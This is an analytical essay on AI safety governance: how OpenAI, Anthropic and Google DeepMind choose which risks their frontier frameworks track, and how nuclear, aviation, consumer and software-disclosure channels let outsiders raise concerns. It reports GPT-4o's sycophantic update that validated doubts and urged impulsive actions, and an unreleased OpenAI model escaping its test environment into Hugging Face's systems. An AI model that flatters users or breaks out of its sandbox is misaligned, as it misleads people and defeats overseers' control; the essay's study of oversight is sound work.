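OpenAI made emotional reliance a standard test but did not add it to its framework for catastrophic risks, which set thresholds and required safeguards. That framework still covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A bad score on emotional reliance could count against a release, but no written rule required this.

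Governments have since begun to write some rules of their own. China issued interim measures on humanlike chatbots in 2026. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, these include mental health risk assessments and limits on usage time. Britain's government also gained new powers over chatbots that year.

This route to the agenda depended on identifiable victims, families willing to sue, and complete records of what the chatbot had written. The engineer has records, but so far nobody has been hurt. If her hospital's agents harm a patient, lawyers may well sue the hospital first, and the company that built the model might never have to explain why it didn't run a longer test.

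## How AI companies decide which concerns reach a release review

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each revise the list of dangerous capabilities in their frontier safety frameworks from time to time. Whoever controls those revisions largely determines which risks a release review has to consider.

### Who can change the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI needs safeguards even to continue developing the model.

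OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be a harm that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

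The hospital engineer's problem would probably fail the severity criterion, because an agent that misreads its own notes might kill several patients but is unlikely to kill thousands. It would also fail the measurement criterion until somebody built her three-week test, and staff have less reason to build a test for a risk the company doesn't track. OpenAI partly addresses this with its "research categories", which cover capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria, such as acting for long periods without human direction. OpenAI has committed to developing tests for them.

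The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the test results and any proposed change to the framework. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision on its recommendations. Leadership can also decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can demand reports.

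OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which covers its legal duties in California and its commitments under the EU's Code of Practice. The people it allows to propose changes to it are all insiders: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief security and compliance officers, the general counsel, and executive leadership. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

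The same document lists support tickets among the ways OpenAI may detect a safety incident, so the engineer's report could start an investigation. But she would still need one of the listed insiders to propose adding a risk. Employees are somewhat better placed, because they can ask for a summary of a model's test results and report suspected violations of the Preparedness Framework. But an employee who thinks the framework leaves out a risk has no violation to report.

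Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force for much of 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release and proposed changes to the policy. The board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy in February 2026 partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and it still calls the policy voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). The current version, 3.4, provides for risk reports and for outside reviewers to examine them (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). The reviewers can criticise these reports, but they start from what Anthropic chose to include.

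At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before a model's broad release, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. A safety case is a documented argument that the model is safe enough. The company involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", according to its *Frontier safety*. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

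| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add or remove a risk | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Under the 2025 rules, the board, on a proposal from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, by issuing a new version |
| Who reviews the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive (2025 rules); outside reviewers of risk reports (2026) | Internal governance body |
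| Who decides on release | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | Internal governance body approves the safety case |
| Who can object | The board can reverse a decision; staff can report violations | Staff could report violations anonymously (2025 rules) | Members of the governance body |
| Way in for outsiders | Experts and assessors whom OpenAI invites | Reviewers of risk reports | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" |

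### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

OpenAI used to track persuasion as well. Under its first framework, from December 2023, a model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In that version, OpenAI also promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had listed yet.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Its main reasons were that the risks of persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions, such as labels that record where a picture or video came from. OpenAI continued to prohibit the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence operations. But the framework no longer set a level of persuasive ability at which a model's release would have to wait for safeguards.

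In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument for dropping persuasion unconvincing. Mowshowitz argues that labels on pictures would be little help if a model could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and that a company should measure a danger long before it becomes a problem. Mowshowitz also put OpenAI's argument to o3, one of the company's own models, which called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

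OpenAI's reasons are public and specific, so it is plausible that it judged persuasion on the merits before excluding it. But OpenAI introduced the five criteria in the same document that removed persuasion, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the criteria first and found that persuasion failed them, or had already decided to drop persuasion. The comparison with nuclear weapons is awkward because OpenAI kept them as a research category, unlike persuasion, when it took them off the tracked list. It removed them from that list because it couldn't study them fully without classified information.

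Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a critical level for harmful manipulation, according to AI News' *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains*. The two companies have similar expertise, so this is fair evidence that a reasonable company could have kept the risk on its list, though it doesn't settle which company was right.

The risk has since returned to one of OpenAI's lists because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory", sets no capability levels, and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. That preference is sensible for influence operations, because a test of the model alone wouldn't reveal a thousand coordinated accounts. But the approach is hard to reconcile with the Code, which calls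 for an evaluation and at least one level that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI may have told the AI Office more than it put in this public summary.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nine days after the date on its new framework, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The old persuasion category would probably not have caught this. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4o's arguments could change people's political opinions, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with the opinions people already have.

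OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give high ratings to responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update went through four kinds of check. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour looked good. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off.

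OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. But no test in the release process measured it, and no tester named it as a concern. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The people deciding on the release therefore had only a vague unease to weigh against good scores, and they approved the release.

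The decision-makers knew about the testers' unease, so this wasn't a nondecision about the update as a whole. But nobody turned that unease into a specific question by asking them whether the model had become too eager to agree with people, which further testing could have answered.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

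The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the people who had tried the model, but he was judging with hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development and that acting on a feeling is risky when there are perhaps hundreds of other signals to check. Suppose there are 100 independent signals, and each gives a false alarm on 1% of sound releases. About 63% of sound releases would then set off at least one alarm, so a company that stopped for every alarm would delay most of them.

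OpenAI could have spent a week finding out what bothered the testers without cancelling the update. Researchers at Anthropic had already published tests for sycophancy in 2023. That makes lack of capacity a less convincing explanation, although OpenAI would still have needed staff time to adapt the tests and decide what score was too high.

Commercial interest may also have played a part, because the measure that prevailed was how much people liked a product that OpenAI sells. Nothing in OpenAI's own account suggests that anyone recognised the danger and kept quiet, but the testers haven't published theirs. The available evidence best supports a mistaken judgement, which the missing test made easier to make.

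OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence came only from testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. Previously, it had used results on these problems mainly to track progress, and they didn't directly block a launch. It also added sycophancy tests, planned early trials with volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even small updates with their known limitations. In October it added tests for emotional reliance. The promise to act on testers' impressions is probably the most important change, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the public may never learn of a release that OpenAI holds back for this reason.

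### When the risk is already on the list

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. The next day, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the finding and a pause in any internal Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements. Eleven days later, the company disclosed that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

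The evidence about Astra was uncertain, as the testers' impressions of GPT-4o had been. OpenAI had treated uncertainty about GPT-4o's personality as a reason to go ahead, but a written threshold made uncertainty about cyberattacks a reason to stop. Some of this difference is justified, because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do far more damage than one that flatters people, which warrants acting on weaker evidence. OpenAI also had a recent scare to learn from.

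In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's corporate structure, counts more than 17,000 individual actions in a single weekend. A release review would have come too late to prevent this, however good its list of risks. The choice that mattered here was which runs to monitor. OpenAI had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

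OpenAI is therefore moving some of its reviews earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. The company was still working on a framework to turn this proposal into rules. If it does, someone will have to decide months before a release which dangers the documentation must cover.

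### What employees can do

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn. They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI had just released most former employees from such agreements, and it published a policy on raising concerns that October. The letter may have helped bring about the policy, but OpenAI was already under pressure over the agreements.

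Part of the argument was about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed that spring for allegedly leaking information. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, a commentary, concludes that if his account is true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext. OpenAI has denied that it dismissed him for raising security concerns. Outsiders can't establish which version is right without the company's records, but in either case, colleagues with doubts might have concluded that raising them was risky.

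California has since made part of the letter law through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

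The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would probably not have covered the GPT-4o testers, who had only a feeling about the model's manner and may not have held jobs the law covers. To be heard, they needed someone to help them work out what was wrong, not protection from retaliation. The attorney general's first annual summary of reports under the law is due in 2027, so there are no official figures yet on how many employees have used it.

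The EU's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 where people who work with AI providers can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. EU protection against retaliation was due to cover these reports from August 2026. The office doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received or what it did about them. Like SB 53, the channel is most useful to people who can identify a broken rule.

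Employees can also act together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A company would find it hard to dismiss a concern with so many signatories as one person's grievance. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. The letter may have contributed, but so may the Hugging Face break-in, which happened only weeks before it. The letter also addressed the government about the whole industry, and didn't try to put a particular item before any company's release review.

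### The case for closed review

Companies have good reasons to keep much of this process private. A detailed report on how a model nearly helped someone make a pathogen could help someone else succeed. Some reviews also have to move quickly, as OpenAI's review of Astra did. The people who built a model usually know more about its weaknesses than an outsider with a week's access.

Security is the strongest of these arguments, but it mainly applies to the details of tests and safeguards. A company could publish how many concerns its staff raised, what subjects they covered and how many reached a decision without helping an attacker much. Speed matters in an emergency, but delaying ChatGPT's personality update by a week would have harmed hardly anyone, and OpenAI commits to reviewing its list of risks only once a year. Closed review gave OpenAI access to expertise but did not ensure that it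 influenced the decision on GPT-4o, which went against the people with the most direct experience of the model.

The disclosed cases are a selected sample, which limits this criticism. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after the public had seen the problem, and it chose to announce the finding about Astra. A company that dropped a sound concern without visible consequences would have little reason to disclose it. The cases show how a concern can get lost, but not how often this happens or which company does it most. A company that publishes a candid account may look worse than one that stays silent.

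Letting outsiders work inside a company is one way to combine security with independent scrutiny. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their work.

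The pilots offer less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

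The topics the assessors study matter as much as their access. Apollo's team will study whether models try to undermine human control, so it has no particular reason to notice a model that flatters people. Transluce is more likely to find a missing test, because it will review the scope of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations as well as their quality. Its pilot, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, lasts six weeks, and the hospital engineer's test alone would take three of them.

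## Channels that let outsiders file a safety concern

OpenAI chose the assessors who now work inside it, and it need not invite them back when the pilots end. Some other fields have channels that let outsiders raise a safety concern without an invitation. Five of these channels have records long enough to compare, although software flaw disclosure has only recently been extended to AI.

| | US nuclear petition | US aviation report | UK super-complaint | European Ombudsman | Software flaw disclosure |
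|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Anyone | Anyone interested in aviation safety | Organisations that meet set criteria | People and organisations with a complaint about EU administration | Anyone, though each company decides what it will consider |
| What the recipient must do | Assess the petition and, if it accepts it, issue a decision | Have an analyst screen the report | Publish an answer, usually within 90 days | Reply, and investigate if there are grounds | Whatever its own policy promises |
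| Who holds the report | The regulator | NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules | The regulator | An office independent of the institution at fault | Usually the company at fault |
| Protection from reprisal | None specific to petitions | NASA removes names; the regulator waives some penalties | An organisation files, so individuals needn't | Confidential treatment on request | Some companies promise not to sue |
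| What becomes public | Accepted petitions and final decisions | Selected reports without names | The regulator's answer | Many of the decisions | Often the flaw, after a deadline |
| Power to compel a remedy | Yes | No | Yes, within the regulator's ordinary powers | No | No |

### Petitions about nuclear plants

Anyone may ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, under section 2.206 of its rules. A board of NRC managers and staff recommends whether to accept the petition. If the NRC accepts it, an office director should propose a decision within 120 days of acknowledging the petition. The director should then invite comments and issue a final decision within 45 days after the comment period ends.

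People filed 38 petitions with the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in fiscal years 2013 to 2016, and the NRC issued no orders in response, according to its Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017).

The lack of orders is strong evidence that the NRC was reluctant to act only if many of the petitions deserved one. If one petition in 20 did, and the NRC always recognised it, there would still be about a 14% chance of seeing no orders in 38 petitions. If one in five did, the chance would be well below one in a thousand. So either few petitions deserved an order or the NRC was reluctant to issue them. The auditors didn't assess whether the petitions were well founded, or count cases in which a plant's owner fixed the problem without an order.

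They did find that staff followed the official guidance and documented their decisions. But some staff found the criteria for rejecting petitions subjective. For example, staff could reject a petition if a "proceeding" was already under way, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Some petitioners complained that the people who made an NRC decision also reviewed challenges to it. That would make it hard for anyone, including the reviewers, to tell whether a concern was rejected out of self-interest or on its merits.

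The NRC did not reliably meet its deadlines. Among the four cases that the auditors examined closely, staff contacted one petitioner 26 days late and issued two proposed decisions 23 and 56 days late. The NRC had promised in 2003 to assess the process periodically, but the auditors found no evidence that it had done so. Its managers agreed with the audit's recommendations to begin these assessments and to clarify the criteria.

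The number of petitions can't explain this record, since the NRC received fewer than ten a year. But some staff told the auditors that they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. In July 2025, the NRC's *2.206 Petition Documents* page listed only two petitions under consideration.

If an AI regulator had a similar rule, the hospital engineer from the invented case could ask it to suspend a model until the company ran a three-week test, and the regulator would have to assess her request. It could still reject every request she made, particularly if the staff assessing them had approved the model.

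### Aviation reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

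The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about such near misses, but pilots had reason not to tell an agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA quotes the FAA's reasoning that this would ensure reporters' anonymity and "increase the flow of information". The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976.

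The FAA pays for the system and gives people who report some protection from fines and action against their licences, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A NASA analyst screens every report and removes anything that could identify the sender. If a report suggests a hazard that needs attention, NASA alerts an organisation that can address it, such as an airport or an aircraft manufacturer, but can't force that organisation to act.

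According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), people have filed more than 2.3 million aviation safety reports, and NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. The reports that didn't lead to alerts may still have been sound. Many probably described known hazards, and researchers can use them to look for patterns that a single report rarely shows.

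NASA says the reporting system contributed considerably to the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which keeps crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight. NASA also says the reports led to early work on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These are the programme's own claims, and other people contributed to both changes. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

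The number of reports is a particularly poor measure of safety. People sent in more than 100,000 in 2023, which NASA called a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. It may be, but people would also have sent more reports if flying had become more dangerous or more people had been flying.

An AI version of the aviation reporting system would be useful when one company's customers find a flaw that other companies' models share, but two features would be hard to copy. Removing names works well when thousands of airline pilots report each month, but if only three hospital groups run agents for ten days at a time, the company could easily guess who had complained. The second feature is the waiver of penalties, which the FAA can offer because it imposes them. An engineer who reports an AI flaw has no licence to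 lose. She might fear her employer or a supplier's lawyers, and a regulator's promise of leniency would bind neither.

### The UK super-complaint

*Super-complaints to OFT* (2007), a section of Britain's Enterprise Act, lets designated consumer groups complain that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The competition regulator must publish a response within 90 days, stating whether it will act and why. Other regulators, such as those for finance and payments, have similar duties.

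The consumer group Which? has filed nine super-complaints, according to its *DSIT consultation on super-complaints for the Online Safety Act*. The best evidence that one had an effect comes from its 2016 complaint about bank transfer fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Victims had no legal right to a refund. In October 2024, eight years after the complaint, the Payment Systems Regulator began requiring firms to reimburse most victims (Which?'s *New bank transfer fraud refund scheme sees 86% of losses refunded*).

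Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the benefits of the new policies exceeded their costs in the short term. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, losses fell by an estimated £73 million a year, and there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams. The share of all claims that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. This evidence is unusually good because it measures money and victims instead of complaints.

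UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted a 19% rise in this kind of fraud in 2025. It attributes the discrepancy to differences in method and argues that figures based only on transaction dates are incomplete. Frontier Economics warns that some fraud may have shifted to payments that the reimbursement rule doesn't cover. Even if the rule worked as the regulator believes, it is hard to say how much of it to credit to a complaint filed eight years earlier, because Which? campaigned on the subject throughout.

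Other super-complaints have had mixed results. Citizens Advice, a charity, complained about the "loyalty penalty", the higher price companies charge customers who don't switch. Two years after regulators began work on it, Citizens Advice expected consumers to save more than £700 million a year if the proposals went ahead in full. But the financial regulator was planning action in only one of the three financial markets the complaint covered.

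The same regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, received a complaint from Which? about home and travel insurance on 23 September 2025 and answered it 86 days later. Insurance Post's *FCA partly rebuffs Which? but widens insurance crackdown* describes a 38-page response. The authority denied that it had done too little about how insurers handle claims, but it accepted that there were problems with sales practices and complicated policies, and it expanded its work on them. As at the NRC, the people answering the complaint were partly judging themselves, but here they had to answer in public and within three months.

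Since January 2026, organisations have also been able to make super-complaints about online safety to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) explains that an organisation must represent users or the public, be independent of the services it complains about, and regularly contribute expertise to public debate. Ofcom decides within 30 days whether the organisation qualifies, and usually answers an admissible complaint within 90.

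The hospital engineer couldn't file one herself. She would have to persuade an eligible organisation to adopt her concern, much as critics of autonomous weapons once needed Human Rights Watch to adopt theirs. The organisation would then have to show that her problem involved a regulated online service, and an agent working inside a hospital probably isn't one.

### Ombudsmen

An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies and recommends remedies but can't order them, so an institution that disagrees can carry on as before. The European Ombudsman, who handled the complaint about AI standards, can inspect documents and publish a finding of maladministration.

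The European Ombudsman's office closed 405 inquiries in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 255 of them (63%), the institution settled the matter or the office achieved at least a partial solution. The office found maladministration in only 17. Institutions responded positively to 72% of the proposals it made in cases closed in 2024.

Some of the remedies were substantial. The EU's asylum agency had released 2 of 76 documents about conditions in migration facilities in Cyprus, and after an inquiry it released 64 more. But the European Commission didn't accept a recommendation to promptly dismiss incomplete applications from companies seeking permission to use dangerous chemicals. The companies can keep using the chemicals while the Commission considers their applications.

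The 72% acceptance rate calls for some caution, because an institution can accept a proposal and then carry it out slowly or not at all. An ombudsman who wants institutions to cooperate may also propose only what they are likely to accept, which is another case of anticipated reactions. A higher acceptance rate could then mean that the ombudsman was asking for less. The office also warns that the rate may miss long-term effects. For example, it investigated the Commission's contacts with tobacco lobbyists in 2016 but could not praise the Commission's response until 2025.

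An AI ombudsman would suit a complaint that an institute had never opened the engineer's report. Unlike the engineer, the ombudsman could look at the file and find out whether anyone had tested her claim. The ombudsman would be less useful if the institute had tested the claim badly, because ombudsmen usually judge whether officials followed a fair procedure, and would need experts to say whether the officials reached the right answer.

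### From software flaws to AI flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and set a date, often 90 days later, on which they will publish the details. This is called coordinated disclosure. The deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason not to ignore the report. The researcher can't order a fix but can publish without the maker's permission.

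Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI in their policies. Among companies that build models, 8% lacked a channel.

Whether a company will consider a report depends on the kind of flaw. Attempts to copy a model through its answers were in scope 90% of the time, jailbreaks 27% and hallucinations 17%. Yet most of the real incidents that Piao and colleagues examined involved unsafe content, which companies accepted less than half the time. Companies have a fair argument for some of these exclusions. Hallucinations, for example, are so common that offering a reward for each one would be impractical.

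These rules also give outsiders a reason to reframe their concerns. The hospital engineer might have a better chance if she called her problem prompt injection (planted text that a model follows as instructions), which was in scope 71% of the time. But the company might then protect its agents from planted text and never run the three-week test.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a fuller system for AI, whose three parts are described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Everyone would use a standard report form. Companies would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. A coordination centre would pass reports to every affected developer and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them.

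The safe harbour made some progress in January 2026, when HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, published one for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action and to relax some of their terms of service, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It is optional and applies only to systems the adopting company owns or controls. If the company that sells the hospital its agents adopted it, a researcher might still have no promise from the developer of the underlying model. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research. OpenAI, for example, selects outside testers through an application process.

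The standard form now exists too. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that only three let people stay anonymous and that one form had 53 fields. It also found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when other models probably have the same flaw. Similarly, the airline in 1974 warned only its own pilots.

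*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a free online form with six required questions. Users can download the resulting report and send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. When it launched in July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

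FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which protects the people who write them and gives attackers less to steal. But this means it can't provide the public record that the 2025 proposal called for, which would let anyone see that a developer had known about a flaw for a year without acting on it. It also places no duty on recipients, so the engineer could send her report to a dozen organisations in an afternoon and all of them could ignore it.

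Governments have mostly taken smaller steps. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has asked researchers how disclosure should work for AI safeguards. Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and the US AI Action Plan are beginning to require incident reports. Under the AI Act, companies must file these reports, and only after something has gone seriously wrong.

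Publication deadlines may also work less well for AI than for ordinary software. A company can often fix a program with a small patch, but it may have to retrain a model to change how it behaves ten days into a task, which could take longer than 90 days. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the company has a fix, anyone can use it. The engineer's report would be safer to publish, since it describes an agent's mistake and offers little help to an attacker.

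### When a bigger inbox changes nothing

Suppose 40 people outside a safety institute each have a different, well-founded concern. Ten of them email the institute, along with 490 people whose concerns are weak. Staff have time to read 100 of the 500 messages, chosen at random, so on average they find two of the well-founded concerns.

The institute then opens a simple web form, and the number of messages doubles. Twenty of the 40 people now write in, along with 980 others. Staff still read 100 messages and find two sound ones. Recall stays at 5%, although the institute can truthfully announce that twice as many people are reporting concerns.

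An institute with no duty to respond can neglect an outside engineer's safety report without breaking any rule. If it must respond to every report by a deadline, somebody has to look at each one. An engineer who hears nothing can then point to the missed deadline, and an auditor can count how many other people are waiting.

Ofcom accepts super-complaints from eligible organisations and reports from individuals through its website. It has no power to investigate individual complaints and tells people to go to the company first. It does use their reports to spot trends, which has some value, since a thousand people describing the same fault may reveal more than one careful report. But a single person who noticed something new would be better off finding an organisation that could file a super-complaint.

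A duty to respond doesn't guarantee a serious answer. An official with a thousand replies to write will probably use a form letter, and the recipients won't know whether anyone thought about what they wrote. Requiring reasons helps, since the engineer could check whether the reasons related to her report. The aviation system works without having to give reporters a verdict, but it pays specialists to screen every report. Both it and the super-complaint require somebody to consider the concern. A published answer mainly lets outsiders check that this happened.

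It also matters who considers a concern. At the NRC, petitions went to the people whose decisions they challenged, whereas NASA neither imposes fines nor sells planes. But independent bodies usually have less power. NASA and the European Ombudsman can only make recommendations, while the regulators that can compel a company to act often have past decisions of their own to defend. An independent body could decide which concerns go forward and a regulator could decide what to do about them, as in aviation. The regulator would then need its own duty to answer, or concerns would stall there instead.

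Protection from reprisal affects whether people file a concern. An engineer at a hospital can't use the protections that some AI company employees now have, and her employer may not want to upset its AI supplier.

### Overload

The strongest objection to giving everyone a right to an answer is that an institution might receive more concerns than it can handle. In 2025 the European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints, 54% more than the year before. The office believes the increase is partly because AI tools suggest the Ombudsman to people with a grievance, and that people also use AI to write their complaints. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the Ombudsman described the pressure on a team of about 75.

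| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints outside the office's mandate | 1,389 | 2,249 | +62% |
| Complaints within it | 875 | 1,241 | +42% |
| All complaints | 2,264 | 3,490 | +54% |
| Inquiries opened | 415 | 492 | +19% |

Most of the extra complaints were about matters the office can't investigate, such as decisions by national authorities. But complaints within its mandate also grew more than twice as fast as inquiries. At its 2024 rate, the office would have opened about 590 inquiries, nearly 100 more than it did.

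Much of that shortfall may be exclusion by judgement rather than staff running out of time for sound complaints. The office can't open an inquiry until the complainant has tried to resolve the matter with the institution concerned, and many of the new complainants hadn't. Complaints that failed such tests rose by 86%. The rise in inquiries suggests that some people with good cases found the office through a chatbot.

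Other complaint bodies report the same pressure. The EU's data protection supervisor received 2,725 complaints in 2025, nearly five times as many as in 2024, and found most of them inadmissible (Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*). The Belgian pensions ombudsman hears from people who have asked an AI tool about their pension and distrust the pension service when its answer differs from the tool's, according to European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints*. An AI safety body might face more of this pressure, since many of the people writing to it would be heavy users of AI.

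In October 2025 the European Ombudsman stopped registering complaints that arrived by email. It now replies with a standard message that explains what it can investigate and directs people to an online form. This inexpensive change has been its most successful remedy so far for complaints outside its mandate, which fell from about 67% of all complaints in the first ten months of the year to 47% in the last two.

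The office's workload fell, but nobody knows whether it now misses more of the good cases. Some people who received the standard message presumably gave up, and some of them may have had a good case. The office sent this message in reply to 459 emails, and could telephone a few of the people who never completed the form to find out why. The risk of missing good cases is greater for a safety body, because a form reflects the problems its designers expected, and the hospital engineer's problem might not be among them.

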